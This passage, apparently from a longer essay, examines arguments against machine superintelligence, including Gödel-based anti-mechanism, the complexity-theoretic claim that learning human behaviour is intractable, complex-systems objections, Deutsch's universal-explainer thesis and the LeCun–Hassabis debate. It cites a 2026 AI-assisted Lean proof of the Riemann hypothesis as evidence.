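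A defender of Lucas could answer that people correct contradictions when they find them, so their considered views are consistent. But a machine could also print a conclusion and later withdraw it. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what a fallible machine like this can guess, test and revise, because it applies only to what a consistent machine can prove. Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible couldn't also be intelligent.

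People also have blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and nobody infers from this that other people's minds are more powerful than his.

Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further and presents general theorems implying that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent. He adds that Gödel didn't think his theorems alone showed that the mind is not a machine. Gödel believed that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetic problems the mind can never solve.

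Even if Lucas were right, the performance claim would be almost unaffected. A machine that couldn't recognize its own Gödel sentence as true might still outdo people at medicine, persuasion, engineering and the rest of mathematics. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

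The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's mathematical library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof.

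The proof shows that an AI can do mathematics at the frontier, at least in partnership with a mathematician. This is strong evidence for the performance claim in mathematics, since the best mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years. But it doesn't refute Lucas. The proof is a derivation from Lean's three standard axioms, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a machine finding one. Lucas's argument is about what a machine can do in principle, so no list of achievements can refute it, and it was never grounds for predicting that machines would fail at a particular open problem.

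How the proof was checked matters more to the argument than the proof itself. One worry was that Lean's logic might contain a flaw that let a false proof through. Two of the checkers therefore come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, but that formal proof assumes set theory. The experts didn't claim simply to see that the system was sound. If they need a computer and a further assumption to trust Lean, it is hard to believe that Penrose could know that a system capturing everything he could work out by reasoning was sound.

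### Learning human behavior from data

A task can be possible in principle and still take longer than anyone could wait. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning humanlike cognition from data is intractable. They grant that thinking is computation, so their argument doesn't depend on denying that minds are computers.

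They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as time allows of situations and what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, that responds as a person might slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

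Here $s$ is a situation, $B$ is the set of all possible responses, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might give in that situation. If a person might give any of 5 out of 100 possible responses, choosing at random succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the program has to beat this by the margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin can shrink as $n$, the length of the situation's description, increases, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

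The proof depends on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a set of inputs, each labeled yes or no, the task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

This sounds easy, but encryption is a good example of why it isn't. Suppose each input is a message and its label is one bit of the encrypted version. Anyone with the secret key can predict every label, but to everyone else the labels look like coin tosses. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues use this result to argue by contradiction:

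- Suppose that some tractable method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
- Give this method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were records of human behavior.
- Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
- If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

The method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which Hirahara ruled out, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

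Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, and computer scientists already knew that no method can learn everything. Human behavior is highly structured; for example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules. A method could therefore be good at learning human behavior and useless on encrypted messages that someone has passed off as human behavior.

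Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, although researchers did so in 2012. It would even show that nobody can train a program to tell dark images from light ones.

One way to repair the proof would be to find tasks like encryption within human behavior, since people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include people's intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, it is unsurprising that a program can't predict the result.

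The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. But they also made the task harder by requiring a method that works on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behavior is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that companies calling AGI inevitable haven't proved it.

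In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproved assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If producing such creatures is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. That much luck is possible, but an argument that depends on it isn't very persuasive.

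The proof also concerns a different goal from superintelligence. Dr. Ingenia's program has to respond as people do, but responding that way would make a machine for proving theorems or breaking into computers less useful.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith also claim a mathematical proof that machines won't equal people. Their argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) is roughly this:

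- Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
- Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for a computer to do what it does.
- A machine as intelligent as a person would need a model of this kind.
- So nobody will build one, let alone a superintelligence.

In a system that is complex in this sense, the parts and their effects on each other keep changing, and the system behaves differently in different surroundings. Data about its past can therefore be a poor guide to its future. The solar system isn't complex in this sense, because it has a nearly fixed set of large bodies that obey unchanging laws, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith consider conversation an especially clear case of a complex system, because each remark changes the context for the next. They predicted that machines wouldn't master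 human language.

The second premise is plausible if "well enough" means well enough to predict what a particular brain will do next year. But an emulated brain would only have to behave like a working brain, not do exactly what the original would have done. Weather models similarly produce realistic weather, even though meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year. Whether such an emulation is feasible depends on scale separation, one of the assumptions in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation.

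The third premise is weaker. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his nervous system, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without a model of a mathematician's brain. Language models are a particularly awkward case for Landgrebe and Smith because they were trained largely on existing text, yet can carry on long conversations that nobody has had before.

Some tasks, such as winning an election or talking a guard into opening a door, do require a machine to anticipate how people will react. But its human rivals have no mathematical model of each other either, and they often guess wrong. A superintelligence would have to predict people better than people do, but not perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against very long plans. If they are right about how unpredictable human societies are, even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a plan would unfold over decades,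 and it would have to keep revising the plan as people do.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has no doubt that machines could equal people, but he denies that they could be *fundamentally* more intelligent. His argument has one part about hardware and another about software.

Deutsch explained the first part in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that a brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program given enough time and memory. Any hardware advantage an AI had would therefore come down to speed and memory, and people could use the same technology to increase their own. Even if mathematical insight, for example, took a special part of the brain, Deutsch argues that an artificial device could do that part's job, because the part would only exchange signals and chemicals with the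 rest of the brain.

The second part comes from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's answer. If the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it is anything else, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. In his view, people are universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation. An AI would be one too, so it couldn't have ideas that people couldn't understand.

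If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence is impossible, in the sense of a mind that surpasses ours as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's. Speed and collective superintelligence would still be possible, and either could be enough for the risk argument. Deutsch also says that people could upgrade themselves, but that would help only if they got the upgrades in time.

### A search that doubles

Universality is about what a computer can do given enough time. Suppose a safe has a row of $n$ switches, each either up or down, and opens for only one combination. Every added switch doubles the number of combinations, so trying all of them at a rate of $r$ per second takes $2^n/r$ seconds.

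| Switches | Combinations | Person, one per second | Machine, a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About a million | 12 days | A thousandth of a second |
| 30 | About a billion | 34 years | 1 second |
| 40 | About a trillion | 35,000 years | 18 minutes |
| 60 | About a billion billion | 37 billion years | 37 years |

The person and the machine follow the same procedure, and either could eventually open any of these safes, but in practice only the machine can open the one with 40 switches. Deutsch accepts this point. He told Patel that there are many cases of the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) that we couldn't solve within the age of the universe.

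Speed also helps little here, because a machine a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more switches in the same time. A better method can help much more. Suppose each switch clicks faintly when it is in the right position. Someone who notices this can set 60 switches one at a time in at most 120 tries, or two minutes, while the machine could need 37 years if it doesn't notice the clicks.

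Deutsch could answer that anyone can learn the trick once somebody explains it. But universality doesn't guarantee that a mind will discover a good method within its lifetime, and discovering good methods is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. If a machine regularly took an hour to find methods that would take humanity a century, and did so by noticing more rather than by trying more combinations, it would be qualitatively better in every way that matters to the risk argument, even if people could follow its explanations afterward.

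### Could people always follow the explanation?

In principle, a person could carry out a superintelligence's program by hand. If the program performed $10^{17}$ operations per second, Bostrom's high estimate for a brain, a person doing one operation per second would need about three billion years to work through one second of its thinking. Even then, the person might not understand any of it. One participant in the online discussion compares someone who relies on pencil and paper to the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows the rules without knowing Chinese.

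The same participant accepts that someone whose brain gradually gained better hardware could come to understand anything. But this future self might be unable to explain what they understood to their present self, just as an adult can't meaningfully explain to a kindergartner how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. The child could learn the individual operations but would have no idea what they were for.

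Another participant argues that a limit on memory is in effect a limit on which theories a person can entertain. This is a good answer to Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism. If an explanation made sense only to a mind that could hold a thousand ideas at once, it could be ordinary science and still be beyond anyone with a human working memory. Nobody knows whether such explanations exist, and people have been good at breaking long explanations into manageable parts.

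The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a small test of Deutsch's view. At ten seconds per line and 2,000 hours a year, reading the original 17 million lines would take nearly 24 years. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, and reading it full-time would take about five weeks. Rubinstein, a mathematician, is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. His draft of November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't fully prove. So far this fits Deutsch's view fairly well, since people seem to be coming to understand the proof, though much more slowly than computers checked it.

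Deutsch's view of apes is a bigger problem for his position. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if someone could transfer the program by making intricate changes to its neurons. On his account, then, apes and people differ mostly in software, yet the difference is large enough that no ape will ever do physics. Minds can evidently differ in kind even if they run on universal hardware.

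His case therefore depends on there being only one such jump, from creatures that can't explain things to creatures that can explain everything. In his book, he suggests only as a guess that every true AI would be a universal explainer like us. A participant in the discussion adds that people couldn't easily discover that they weren't universal, because they couldn't think of the ideas that were beyond them.

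### LeCun and Hassabis on general brains

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly with another prominent AI researcher about how general human intelligence is. LeCun dismissed the whole concept of artificial general intelligence, arguing that even people aren't really generalists (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

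Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" and described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He wrote that the architecture of such a system could, in theory, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

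Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answered Hassabis in a later paper, writing that the human brain covers "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

A simple count supports this. If a problem supplies 100 yes-or-no facts and asks for a yes-or-no answer, the facts can combine in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ possible answer keys. If $10^{16}$ bits are enough to describe a brain, it can be in at most $2^{10^{16}}$ different states, and each state produces at most one answer key. All possible human brains together could therefore produce almost none of the keys. But nearly all the keys are patternless, and hardly anyone would want to know them. No computer of a realistic size could produce more than a tiny fraction of them either.

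Hassabis and LeCun are both right, but Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun is describing what it does well with the resources it has. Superintelligence is a matter of performance with limited resources, so LeCun's point is more relevant, and it counts against Deutsch. Evolution shaped human brains for recognizing faces, using language and living in groups, not for number theory or chip design. In fields like those, a machine with different specialties could see at once what takes people years to work out, even if its hardware were no more universal than a brain.
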